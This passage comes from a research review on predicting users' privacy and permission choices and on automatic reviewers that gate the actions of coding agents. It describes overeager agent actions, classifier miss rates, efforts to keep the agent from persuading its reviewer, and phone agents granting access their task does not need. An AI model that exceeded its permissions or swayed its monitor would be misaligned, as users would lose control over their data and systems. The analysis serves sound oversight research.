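The next table shows how the hybrid's errors changed as it received more of each user's history. The error counts and the accuracies for 2–8 and 3–12 past tasks are calculated from the reported error rates.

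| Policy | Accuracy | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 69.3% | 2,319 | 0 |
| Hybrid, no history | 66.9% | 710 | 1,799 |
| Hybrid, 1–4 past tasks | 77.7% | 589 | 1,096 |
| Hybrid, 2–8 past tasks | 82.1% | 492 | 860 |
| Hybrid, 3–12 past tasks | 83.7% | 434 | 802 |
| Hybrid, 4–16 past tasks | 85.1% | 352 | 776 |

With no history, the hybrid had only participants' demographics and general attitudes to go on, and it was less accurate than allowing everything.

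Decisions from the first one to four tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mostly by reducing wrongful refusals, which fell by 703, while wrongful grants fell by only 121. A new user would therefore notice the assistant becoming less obstructive well before it had learned most of what she wants to keep private. One possible reason is that a short history contains few refusals, since participants averaged 29 approvals and 13 refusals each.

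Each task involved several pieces of data, so a history of one to four tasks contained more than one to four answers. The average participant gave about 42 answers in total, so the shortest history probably contained about eight.

The researchers compared their models with one another, but not with a simple rule such as repeating a person's most common answer in the same domain. That rule might do well, because about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart home tasks. As with the Defaulters in the phone study, some of the model's accuracy probably comes from people who give the same answer every time.

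All the answers came from a single session of about 18 minutes, so the test shows that people's answers are consistent over that time, but not whether they would give the same answers a month later. Accuracy also varied widely with the person and the type of data.

### The answers left out of the test

The 7,563 answers are all either "always share" or "never share". Wu and colleagues excluded every answer in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again, and every participant who gave definite answers in fewer than five tasks.

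This choice gives clear labels but removes more than half of the data. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%. For the other 55.5%, they wanted to decide again next time. The 85.1% accuracy therefore applies only to requests that participants were willing to let the assistant settle. For the rest, an automatic "allow" or "refuse" would go against the participant's wish to decide.

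Many of the missing answers are about the documents that matter most. In the travel tasks, the assistant fetched items such as passport scans and visas from cloud storage. Participants chose "always share" for 18% of these requests and "never share" for 16%. The test could not include the remaining answers, about two-thirds of the total for these documents.

### Whether participants would endorse the predictions

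In this study, a prediction is correct if it matches the participant's answer, but some of those answers were based on a misunderstanding. When participants wrongly thought that a task needed some data, they chose "always share" in 30.2% of cases and "never share" in 9.5%, so about three-quarters of their definite answers were approvals. A model that learned from these answers would approve unnecessary sharing and still be scored as accurate.

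It is unclear how much this affected the 85.1%. Wu and colleagues say that after their first two findings they analyse only data the tasks needed, but a later table also includes unnecessary data. If the test left out the planted items, it did not measure how the model handles an agent that requests more data than it needs. If the test included them, some of the model's answers may have been marked correct for repeating participants' mistakes.

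The study shows that a person's answers about some described cases help predict their answers about others, but not that people would endorse those answers on review. The table of beliefs about the tasks suggests that many of the approvals might have changed if participants had known which items were unnecessary.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Two teams reanalysed the survey's original answers in 2026. They tested other ways of predicting those answers but did not repeat the survey with new people.

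Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, kept all four kinds of answer and tried to predict whether a person would choose "always share" or one of the other three. Their model, PATH, is built for permissions that depend on one another. For example, an agent that may place an order must also be allowed to use the card. PATH multiplies the probability of each permission by the probabilities of the permissions it depends on, so it never gives permission to place the order a higher probability than permission to use the card.

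PATH was trained on 150 of the participants and 500 artificial ones that ChatGPT generated from them. It was then tested on 51 people whose answers it had not seen, using only background information such as age, AI use and attitudes to privacy. Given an "always share" answer and a different answer, both picked at random, PATH scores the "always share" answer higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

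PATH's yes-or-no predictions were weaker, with Cui and colleagues reporting an F1 score of 0.41. F1 combines precision with the share of "always share" answers that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. If a third of the test answers were "always share", as in the original survey, predicting "always share" every time would score about 0.5. PATH would beat that rule only if fewer than about 25% of the test answers were "always share". The best of the four other methods tested scored 0.36, so the difficulty seems to lie more in predicting strangers' answers from their backgrounds than in PATH's design.

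Flemings and Annavaram reached a similar conclusion with language models. They combined the survey with four other studies of privacy and AI, took 200 people from each, and asked nine models to answer as each person would. The models received personal information but no past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right answer 40.4% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two.

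Adding descriptions of people's experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy to the prompts raised the models' average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, to 38.6%. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that the prompts lacked the information needed to tell people apart.

People's attitudes to privacy often predicted their answers less well than their experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, in which people act against what they say about privacy. However, the "behaviour" in their data is largely survey answers, including those about MIRA. The result is therefore better evidence that general attitudes predict specific answers poorly than that people act against what they say.

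Other recent systems use past decisions. Flemings and Annavaram describe work by Fawaz and colleagues (2026) that condenses a user's earlier privacy decisions into a written profile, which a language model uses to predict new ones. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses programmers' decisions and feedback to learn guidelines for when a coding agent should ask for input. Hedwig can adjust as programmers' preferences change, whereas the survey recorded each person's preferences only once.

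*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) proposes ARIEL, a system that judges a new request from a user's earlier decisions and gives reasons the user can trace. If the earlier decisions do not contain enough information, ARIEL should pass the request to the user. This would help with unfamiliar requests, but the system defines success as reflecting the user's earlier decisions, so an approval the user gave by mistake would still count as a good reason to approve the next request like it.

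## Does a written statement of preferences help a model decide as its author would?

A short written statement helps a model match its author's decisions, but only slightly on average. In the main test of the idea, by Groschupp and colleagues, GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual users' decisions with no information about them, and 70.4% with their privacy statements. The effect varied widely between people, from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33 across the two models that received statements.

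### How the study worked

The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei, recruited people in the United States and Britain and kept 307 of 393 submissions. Participants imagined setting up an automated assistant on their phone. They answered four questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they weighed privacy against convenience, which kinds of information they found sensitive, and how they decided whom to trust. Their answers, which took a median of 8.3 minutes, formed the privacy statement.

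Participants then decided on requests from 14 popular apps. For 36 requests, they saw only the app and the type of data. For another 16, they also read a description of the situation. Excluding answers such as "not sure" left 14,682 decisions.

| Type of request | Number | Example | Participants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 84 | Spotify wants the microphone | 60% |
| Essential | 6 | WhatsApp wants the camera when the user starts a video call | 8% |
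| Discretionary | 15 | Tinder wants the user's contacts, to hide her profile from people she knows | 54% |
| Sensitive | 6 | Instagram wants the camera when the user likes a post | 55% |

Two of the researchers sorted the requests that came with a scenario. A request was essential if the user's action could not work without it. It was sensitive if it brought no clear benefit or had nothing to do with what the user was doing. "Sensitive" therefore describes the request, not the data. They took the expert answer to be "allow" for essential requests and "refuse" for sensitive ones. Discretionary requests have no expert answer because they depend on taste.

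No single standard would have worked for all four types. A participant's own answer may be a mistake, the majority's answer ignores individual differences, and expert answers exist for only 12 of the 111 requests. Groschupp and colleagues therefore compared the models' decisions with all three, and with participants' later ratings of those decisions.

### What a model does without a statement

Six models first judged each request without any information about the user. Their answers matched those of the majority of participants on 75% (DeepSeek-V3) to 86% (GPT-4.1) of the requests. All six allowed every essential request. The majority of participants refused four of the six sensitive requests, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three.

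Matching the majority is easier than matching individuals. If 60% of people would refuse a request, a model that refuses it matches the majority but is wrong for the other 40%. Participants were often divided. More than three-quarters gave the same answer on only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests and 38 of the 84 without a scenario. GPT-4o and Mistral, the two models the researchers later personalised, matched only about 67% of individual decisions. The rate was 91% for some participants and 27% for one.

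### What the statement added

The researchers then ran both models again with each participant's statement in the prompt. The table compares GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions to the score from always giving the more common answer.

| Type of request | Without statement | With statement | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 67.8% | 71.0% | 60% (refuse) |
| Discretionary | 57.0% | 65.9% | 54% (refuse) |
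| Essential | 92.2% | 91.4% | 92% (allow) |
| Sensitive | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55% (refuse) |
| All | 66.5% | 70.4% | 56% (refuse) |

The average participant made about 48 decisions, so the statement let GPT-4o match roughly two more per participant. Most of the benefit came on discretionary requests, as it should, where agreement rose 9 points. On sensitive requests, GPT-4o with a statement predicted participants' decisions no better than a rule that always refuses. Mistral improved less overall, from 67.4% to 69.9%.

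Written statements also made GPT-4o stricter. Its wrongful grants fell from 16.4% to 10.4% of all decisions, while its wrongful refusals rose from about 17% to 19%. This is an improvement if a leak is worse than an interruption. But Mistral became less strict about sensitive requests, allowing 15% of them without statements and 24% with them, because some participants had written that they were relaxed about permissions.

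A statement only partly overrides a model's own tendencies. More than two-thirds of participants refused each of 31 requests without a scenario. Without a statement, GPT-4o refused 28 of these and allowed 3. With statements, it refused the 28 in 91% of cases on average, but the other 3 in only 35%. Groschupp and colleagues did not study this effect systematically, but it suggests that two products given the same statement could treat the same user differently.

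### Statements that contradict their authors

The researchers read the statements of the participants whose agreement changed most. Those whose agreement rose had usually stated strong preferences and then acted on them. One wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and preferred an app's full functionality to guarding data. Another allowed permissions while using an app for directions and disabled them afterwards. A generic model works badly for people with such firm habits because it treats everyone as roughly average, and a sentence or two is enough to correct it.

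Some of the participants whose agreement with the model fell had written equally strong statements but contradicted them, either by writing a permissive statement and refusing a lot or by writing a restrictive one and allowing a lot. Suppose a participant writes that apps can have whatever they ask for, then refuses 33 of 48 requests. A model that follows her statement and allows everything matches 15 of her decisions (31%), while one that ignores it and always refuses matches 33 (69%). In the study, the lowest agreement for any participant fell from 27% without a statement to 17% with one.

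For other participants, the statement made the model less accurate because they had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. A statement like "it depends on the app" is true but gives the model little information for predicting what its author would decide.

The contradictions resemble the privacy paradox, but they arose without most of its usual causes. Participants wrote the statement and made the decisions in the same half-hour session, with no real reward from an app and no exchange of data. Both are stated preferences, though the statement is general and the decisions are specific. The mismatch therefore fits Solove's distinction between attitudes and particular decisions better than it fits the idea that people abandon their principles when tempted. Exaggerated concern about privacy can't be the whole explanation either, since some people were stricter in their decisions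 than in their statements.

The study does not show how common such contradictions are, because the researchers read only the extreme cases. Not all the failures were the participants' fault. When participants later rejected a model's decision, their most common reason (42% of those given) was that it had not considered their personal preferences. Participants may have left those preferences out of their statements, or the model may have given them too little weight.

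### Could people write better statements?

GPT-4o tended to agree slightly more with participants who wrote longer statements. The correlation between length and agreement was 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation in agreement between participants. Length may not be the cause, because people who write more may also answer more carefully.

The topic and format of the questions made no statistically significant difference to agreement. Some participants answered questions about sharing information in general, and others about phone apps. Some filled in a form, and others talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. Median agreement in the four resulting groups ranged from 69% to 73%. Groschupp and colleagues see this as a reason to collect general statements, which an assistant could reuse in other settings. The result could equally mean that the phone-focused questions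 failed to draw out the details that would have helped.

Adding examples or corrections did not help much either. When GPT-4o received eight of each participant's decisions along with the statement, overall agreement fell by 1%, with fewer wrongful grants and more wrongful refusals. For the 71 participants who had suggested concrete corrections, adding those corrections raised agreement by 1%, or by 2% when combined with the eight decisions.

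That result is surprising, since Wu and colleagues found that a short history of decisions improved predictions considerably. The two studies differ in their models, prompts and requests, and eight random decisions may not help much in predicting the next one. A larger comparison suggests that the content of a description matters more than whether it is in plain words. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that condenses a person's survey answers into a short written description. It compares descriptions based on general attitudes with descriptions based on specific choices. The table shows how often predictions from each kind matched the person's other choices.

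| Survey | Description based on general attitudes | Description based on specific choices |
|---|---|---|
| Data sharing by smart-home assistants (1,737 people in Britain) | 67% | 87% |
| Biometric log-in (830 people in the United States) | 50% | 63% |

Reported habits and answers to described cases count as choices in the second column, so this too is a comparison between kinds of stated preference. The 87% is also partly due to the smart-home survey asking many questions of the same form. Even so, the descriptions in that survey predicted new answers about as well as the full record did, with an average length of 431 tokens (words or parts of words), about a twentieth of the length of the answers they were based on.

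A few hundred words can hold enough information to predict many of a person's choices, but people don't write those words when asked about their attitudes. A model could instead draft the statement from the user's decisions. She could still read and correct it, which is the main advantage of a written statement, but the draft would repeat any mistakes in her decisions.

General attitudes may go out of date more slowly than specific choices. Fawaz and colleagues used descriptions of Americans surveyed in 2014 to predict how a different sample answered questions about behaviour in 2023. The predicted and actual distributions of answers overlapped by 81% when the descriptions were based on attitudes, and by 68% when they were based on behaviour. These figures describe whole populations, so they don't show that one person's statement stays accurate for nine years.

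### When users reviewed the model's decisions

After making their own decisions, participants saw up to eight decisions that a model had made using their statement, each with a justification. They rated 1,446 of these decisions, including 1,298 on requests they had already decided themselves. When the model agreed with them, they approved of its decision 99.4% of the time. In 611 cases, the model had refused what they allowed or allowed what they refused.

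| Participant's first answer | Cases | Sided with the model | Did not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 326 | 59.8% | 30.7% | 9.5% |
| Allow once | 65 | 64.6% | 24.6% | 10.8% |
| Refuse | 220 | 27.3% | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| All | 611 | 48.6% | 42.1% | 9.3% |

When the model disagreed with them, people who had allowed a request usually accepted its refusal, while people who had refused one usually kept their answer. If the ratings reflect preferences that people endorse, many of the original approvals were mistakes, and a model that failed to predict them served the user well.

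But participants had read the model's reasons by then. Groschupp and colleagues say these reasons can be persuasive, and suggest that such a model could nudge people towards safer choices. A nudge changes what people think, so the ratings can't simply show what participants thought before they read the reasons.

Simple deference to the machine, one form of persuasion, cannot fully explain these figures. If participants had only deferred, they should have accepted its refusals and its decisions to allow at the same rate. They accepted 60% of the refusals but only 27% of the decisions to allow. Equal deference could therefore account for at most 27 of the 60 percentage points, and the other 33 must have another cause.

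That could be genuine reconsideration. When participants accepted a refusal of something they had first allowed, 60% of their reasons were that the model had accounted for technical details or how the app works, and 37% were that it had accounted for their personal preferences. An informed review is meant to let people change their minds when they learn a relevant fact. But a warning may also be more persuasive than a reassurance, whatever its merits. Refusing had no consequences in this study, since no participant lost a feature they wanted.

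The cases are hard to judge. In one sensitive request, a user starts looking for accommodation on Airbnb for a trip in three months, and the app asks for her current location. Only 29% of participants refused, but GPT-4o, given their written statements, refused for 88% of them. The expert answer is to refuse, because the search doesn't depend on where she is now. The rating looks the same whether a participant who switches to refusing has learned this and corrected an error, or already knew it, didn't mind, and was talked out of a preference.

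The study could not separate the two because it had no group that reviewed the decisions without reasons, and no group that read equally good reasons for the opposite decision. The ratings are good evidence that many first answers were not firm, but weaker evidence that the model's answers were what people really wanted.

### How the adjusted scores are built

Groschupp and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o with a statement succeeded on 79% to 99% of requests, depending on their type. These figures are much higher than its 70.4% agreement with users because they give the model credit for some of its disagreements. If *a* is the share of decisions on which model and user agreed, and *c* is the share of disagreements in which the model counts as right, then:

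adjusted score = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

For requests without a scenario, *a* is 0.7098. Participants sided with the model in 107 of the 195 disagreements they rated, so *c* is 0.5487 and the score is 0.7098 + 0.2902 × 0.5487, or 86.9%. For essential and sensitive requests, the researchers also calculated the score using the share of disagreements where the model gave the expert answer as *c*.

| Type of request | Agreement | Adjusted by users' ratings | Adjusted by expert answers |
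|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 71.0% | 86.9% | – |
| Discretionary | 65.9% | 80.0% | – |
| Essential | 91.4% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Sensitive | 55.3% | 78.9% | 93.5% |

The method assumes that the rated disagreements represent the rest. For requests without a scenario, 195 ratings stand in for about 3,000 disagreements. The method also treats approval after reading the model's reasons as proof that the model was right.

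Another assumption is that the model and the participant are never wrong about the same request. The formula can only raise the score, because it rescores disagreements but not agreements. The expert answer to the sensitive requests was to refuse. GPT-4o allowed 13.5% of them, and in about half of those cases the participant had too. The formula counts these shared errors as successes. Measured against the expert answer, GPT-4o was right on 86.5% of sensitive requests, rather than the 93.5% the formula gives.

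The same formula can be applied to the participants' first answers. These agreed with the model's decisions on 70.4% of all requests, and participants rejected the model's decision in 42.1% of the rated disagreements. Counting each rejection as a case where the first answer was right gives participants an adjusted score of about 83%, compared with 85% for the model. On this measure, the model's decisions matched people's reviewed judgement only slightly more often than their own first answers did.

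### The check against real phones

To see whether these hypothetical decisions resembled real ones, the researchers compared them with the permissions that 184 participants said they had granted on their own phones, for up to five of the apps. In 472 cases, a participant had granted a permission on the phone and also decided on it in the study. The two decisions matched in 365 of those cases (77.3%).

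This is better than chance, since participants allowed only 40% of requests without a scenario. But the check covers only grants, because the phone settings don't reliably show refusals. It doesn't measure how often people allowed requests in the study that they would refuse on their phone, so someone who allowed everything in the study would match perfectly.

In the other 107 cases, participants refused permissions in the study that they had granted on their phones. The gap in Norberg's experiment was in the same direction. These participants may also have forgotten an old grant, tapped "Allow" without thinking, or changed their minds since.

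### Newer models and AI agents

The models that received statements, GPT-4o from 2024 and Mistral Medium 3 from 2025, are now old. A newer model might interpret a statement better, but it cannot recover what the author left out. When Flemings and Annavaram gave 2026 models people's questionnaire answers, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Telling two of the models to reason through established theories of privacy decisions didn't help either.

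The results support the finding that statements help some people more than others. Without a description of the user, the models treated everyone as an average user. Adding one raised accuracy by 8.5 points for people with strong privacy concerns and moderate AI experience, but by only 1.1 points for unconcerned people with a lot of AI experience.

Newer models make better use of past decisions. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, tested how well 12 models predicted whether people would accept different ways of disclosing private information to others. Given a person's answers in six earlier situations, GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.0%, while some smaller models stayed near 60%. The earlier answers raised accuracy by up to 11.4 points, compared with 4 points from the statements given to GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and each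 earlier situation included nine answers, but it suggests that a more capable model helps most when the prompt contains decisions to learn from.

Results from phone apps also may not carry over well to agents. The phone study covered six types of data and well-known apps, and it assumed that no app would plant instructions to trick the model. An agent handles far more kinds of data and reads text from strangers. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* also cites earlier research that people's preferences can change when an agent does the sharing.

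The phone study's model had no task of its own to finish, and its designers recommend keeping it separate from the agent that does the work. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines the alternative, in which agents operating a phone answer ordinary permission dialogs themselves. It describes how the pressure to complete a harmless task can lead an agent to grant access the task doesn't need. An agent with a privacy statement in its prompt would have to weigh that statement against the instruction to finish the task.

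## Do automatic reviewers do better than users' own approvals in working products?

Automatic reviewers probably stop more dangerous actions than most users clicking through prompts, but no published test shows that they follow an individual user's wishes more closely. The evidence comes from programming agents, whose makers have replaced many permission prompts with a second model that checks each action. These reviewers' decisions take effect, unlike those of the classifiers in the phone study and the MIRA survey.

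### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan.

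Each action goes through the same checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's written rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Files that hold the project's history or the agent's own settings are exceptions, and the first attempt to read outside the project prompts the user.
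3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, mainly commands and network access.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason.

Written rules are therefore checked before the classifier runs. The main exception is that auto mode suspends allow rules that would approve nearly anything, such as `python:*`.

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's actions (except simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) adds that the company also removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Of the combinations the company tried, a version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

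The classifier also applies rules written in ordinary sentences, which users and their employers can extend. According to Anthropic, "hard" denials apply whatever the user says, while "soft" denials apply unless a listed exception or the user's explicit request covers the action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a project's code, but "force-push this branch" does.

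A user can also set limits as she works. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban. But Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message containing the ban, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for a guarantee.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. She can also open a list of blocked actions and allow a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting her, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action. If the agent is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and carries on.

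Auto mode is less personalized than the models that learned from users' past answers. The listed inputs to its classifier do not include approvals from earlier sessions, although earlier answers improved predictions most in the phone study and the MIRA survey. Everyone starts with the same default rules, and users change the outcome mainly through what they write, so the classifier relies more on stated preferences than on revealed ones.

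### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the March article. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a nearly identical rate for Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. In a week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

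The approval rate alone can't show that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes its figure as a sign that they do. As with the 93 approvals that Nora and Omar shared, a careful user and one who misses most of the requests she doesn't want could produce the same log. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because newer models may make fewer unwanted requests.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which Anthropic contrasts with the 3% of permission prompts they refuse. However, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and it lets the user say what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for revision. A plan for an afternoon's work also contains more to disagree with than a single command that runs some tests. The contrast makes it more plausible that users approve permission prompts without paying attention, but it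 doesn't measure how often they do.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started with a similar setting. The approval rates therefore cover only people who still see prompts, and they may be more careful than the rest.

In an independent survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

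*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was similar (61%) among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents.

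For any single type of action, though, only a minority said they often approved requests without close review, from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are, but the results suggest that developers save their attention for requests that look risky.

### The trial with planted commands

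To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. The counts in the table are derived from the totals Anthropic reports.

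| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. If Anthropic had asked them about every command the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six more, raising the total from 937 to 943.

The trial also measured approval fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the later figure may overrepresent people who click quickly instead of reading. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start.

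Low stakes may explain more of it, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command put no one's own files at risk. But they knew the study was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which also put nothing real at risk. The experiment described each action in plain language, and participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. The two experiments measure different things, but the comparison suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. It may partly reflect how hard it is to read a command in the middle of other work.

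The trial result also leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. The 89% is hard to interpret without that rate, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The most detailed error rates come from Anthropic's March article. In the classifier's first stage, a fast filter flagged anything suspicious. In the second, the model reasoned about the flagged actions before making a final decision.

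| Test | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by the agent for Anthropic employees | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Missed a leak | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the unnecessary blocks but let more dangerous actions through, the same trade-off as lowering the threshold for allowing a request.

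An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they are closer to real users' wishes than the planted commands are. With only 52 cases, however, a miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Harmless actions are so common that wrong blocks can outnumber correct ones even if only 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked. If 20 of 10,000 actions were overeager, these rates would give about 17 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones. A wrong block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way, but an overeager action that the reviewer misses may be impossible to undo.

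In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

Parts of the March article are now out of date. The approval rate is now given as 97% instead of 93%, and unattended runs no longer end after repeated blocks. Its error rates are for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the current default is Sonnet 5. The August article gives no new results for the same three tests, so the March error rates are only a rough guide to the current system.

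The March article also warned that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still recommends Manual mode for sensitive work. The company claims that the classifier does better than a typical user, which leaves open whether it does better than an attentive one.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live company database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

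This comparison comes closer to measuring what users want, because it excludes harm they asked for. It also treats a user's written request as better evidence of what she wants than her approval. If she tapped "Allow" on a harmful command she never requested, the harm still counts as unintended.

The result does not show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Manual mode also keeps the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends, so some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt.

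The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions its safety systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged, for example, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, about 6 in 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

### Reviewers at Amazon and OpenAI

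Amazon launched Kiro's reviewer in November 2026 and leaves it off by default. The user's own rules apply first. For everything else, a language model approves actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro returns to asking the user and gives the reason.

Giri and Raina describe a week of use inside Amazon. Out of every 1,000 actions, the rules settled about 700 and the automatic reviewer handled about 300. The reviewer approved roughly 291 of those, passed about 6 to the user and blocked fewer than 3. Its coverage, the share of actions it decided without asking the user, was therefore about 98%.

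These figures show how rarely the reviewer interrupts people, but not how often it is right. It approved about the same share of requests as Kiro's users did, but two reviewers that each approve 97 of 100 requests could refuse entirely different ones. The reviewer also currently runs on an Anthropic model, so Kiro is not a fully independent test of the technology.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Its automatic reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases and asked the user in the other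 3. In manual mode, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The same researchers ran the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This compares the reviewer directly with users' real decisions, but only with their approvals, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions. OpenAI obtained these results with GPT-5.4, which it has since replaced with newer models.

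OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what information a reviewer should receive. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer usually receives the results of the agent's actions and the messages the agent shows the user. Anthropic removes both. When Anthropic tried including them, its classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, though the result may differ for OpenAI's reviewer. The accuracy figures for these reviewers all come from companies that sell the agents, since the independent surveys cover only users' own approvals.

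### Danger and the user's wishes

Almost any user who read the planted commands in Anthropic's trial would refuse them. The trial therefore doesn't measure how well automatic reviewers match users on requests where reasonable people differ, such as whether an agent may publish a finished change without showing it to anyone first.

The company sets the reviewer's default answer to such requests. In March, Anthropic's default rules blocked the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the central copy of its code, but the current rules allow it. Users' wishes surely didn't all reverse within eight months. Anyone who still wants to decide each time has to write an "ask" rule.

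Users also stop agents for reasons other than danger. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Some of the 3% of prompts that users refuse may therefore be harmless requests that would have wasted their time. A reviewer that looks for serious harm will approve many of these.

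Automatic reviewers sometimes overrule a user's explicit wishes. Claude Code's hard denials apply whatever the user says, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Codex, she can approve a refused action for one retry, but OpenAI notes that the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. These limits may well protect her or her employer, but they enforce a safety policy rather than predict what she wants.

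A test of faithfulness must keep the action the same and change what the user wants. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with 50 scenarios, each in four versions that differ in what the user has authorised. A reviewer that judges only how dangerous an operation is would give the same answer whether or not the user had authorised it.

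## For which data, people and situations do the predictions fail?

Predictions fail most often for data that people disagree about, such as payment details, and for people whose answers vary a lot between domains. They also fail when a user's circumstances change after the model has learned from her. More data reduces some of these errors, but usually only if it comes from the same user and is recent.

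### Data that people disagree about

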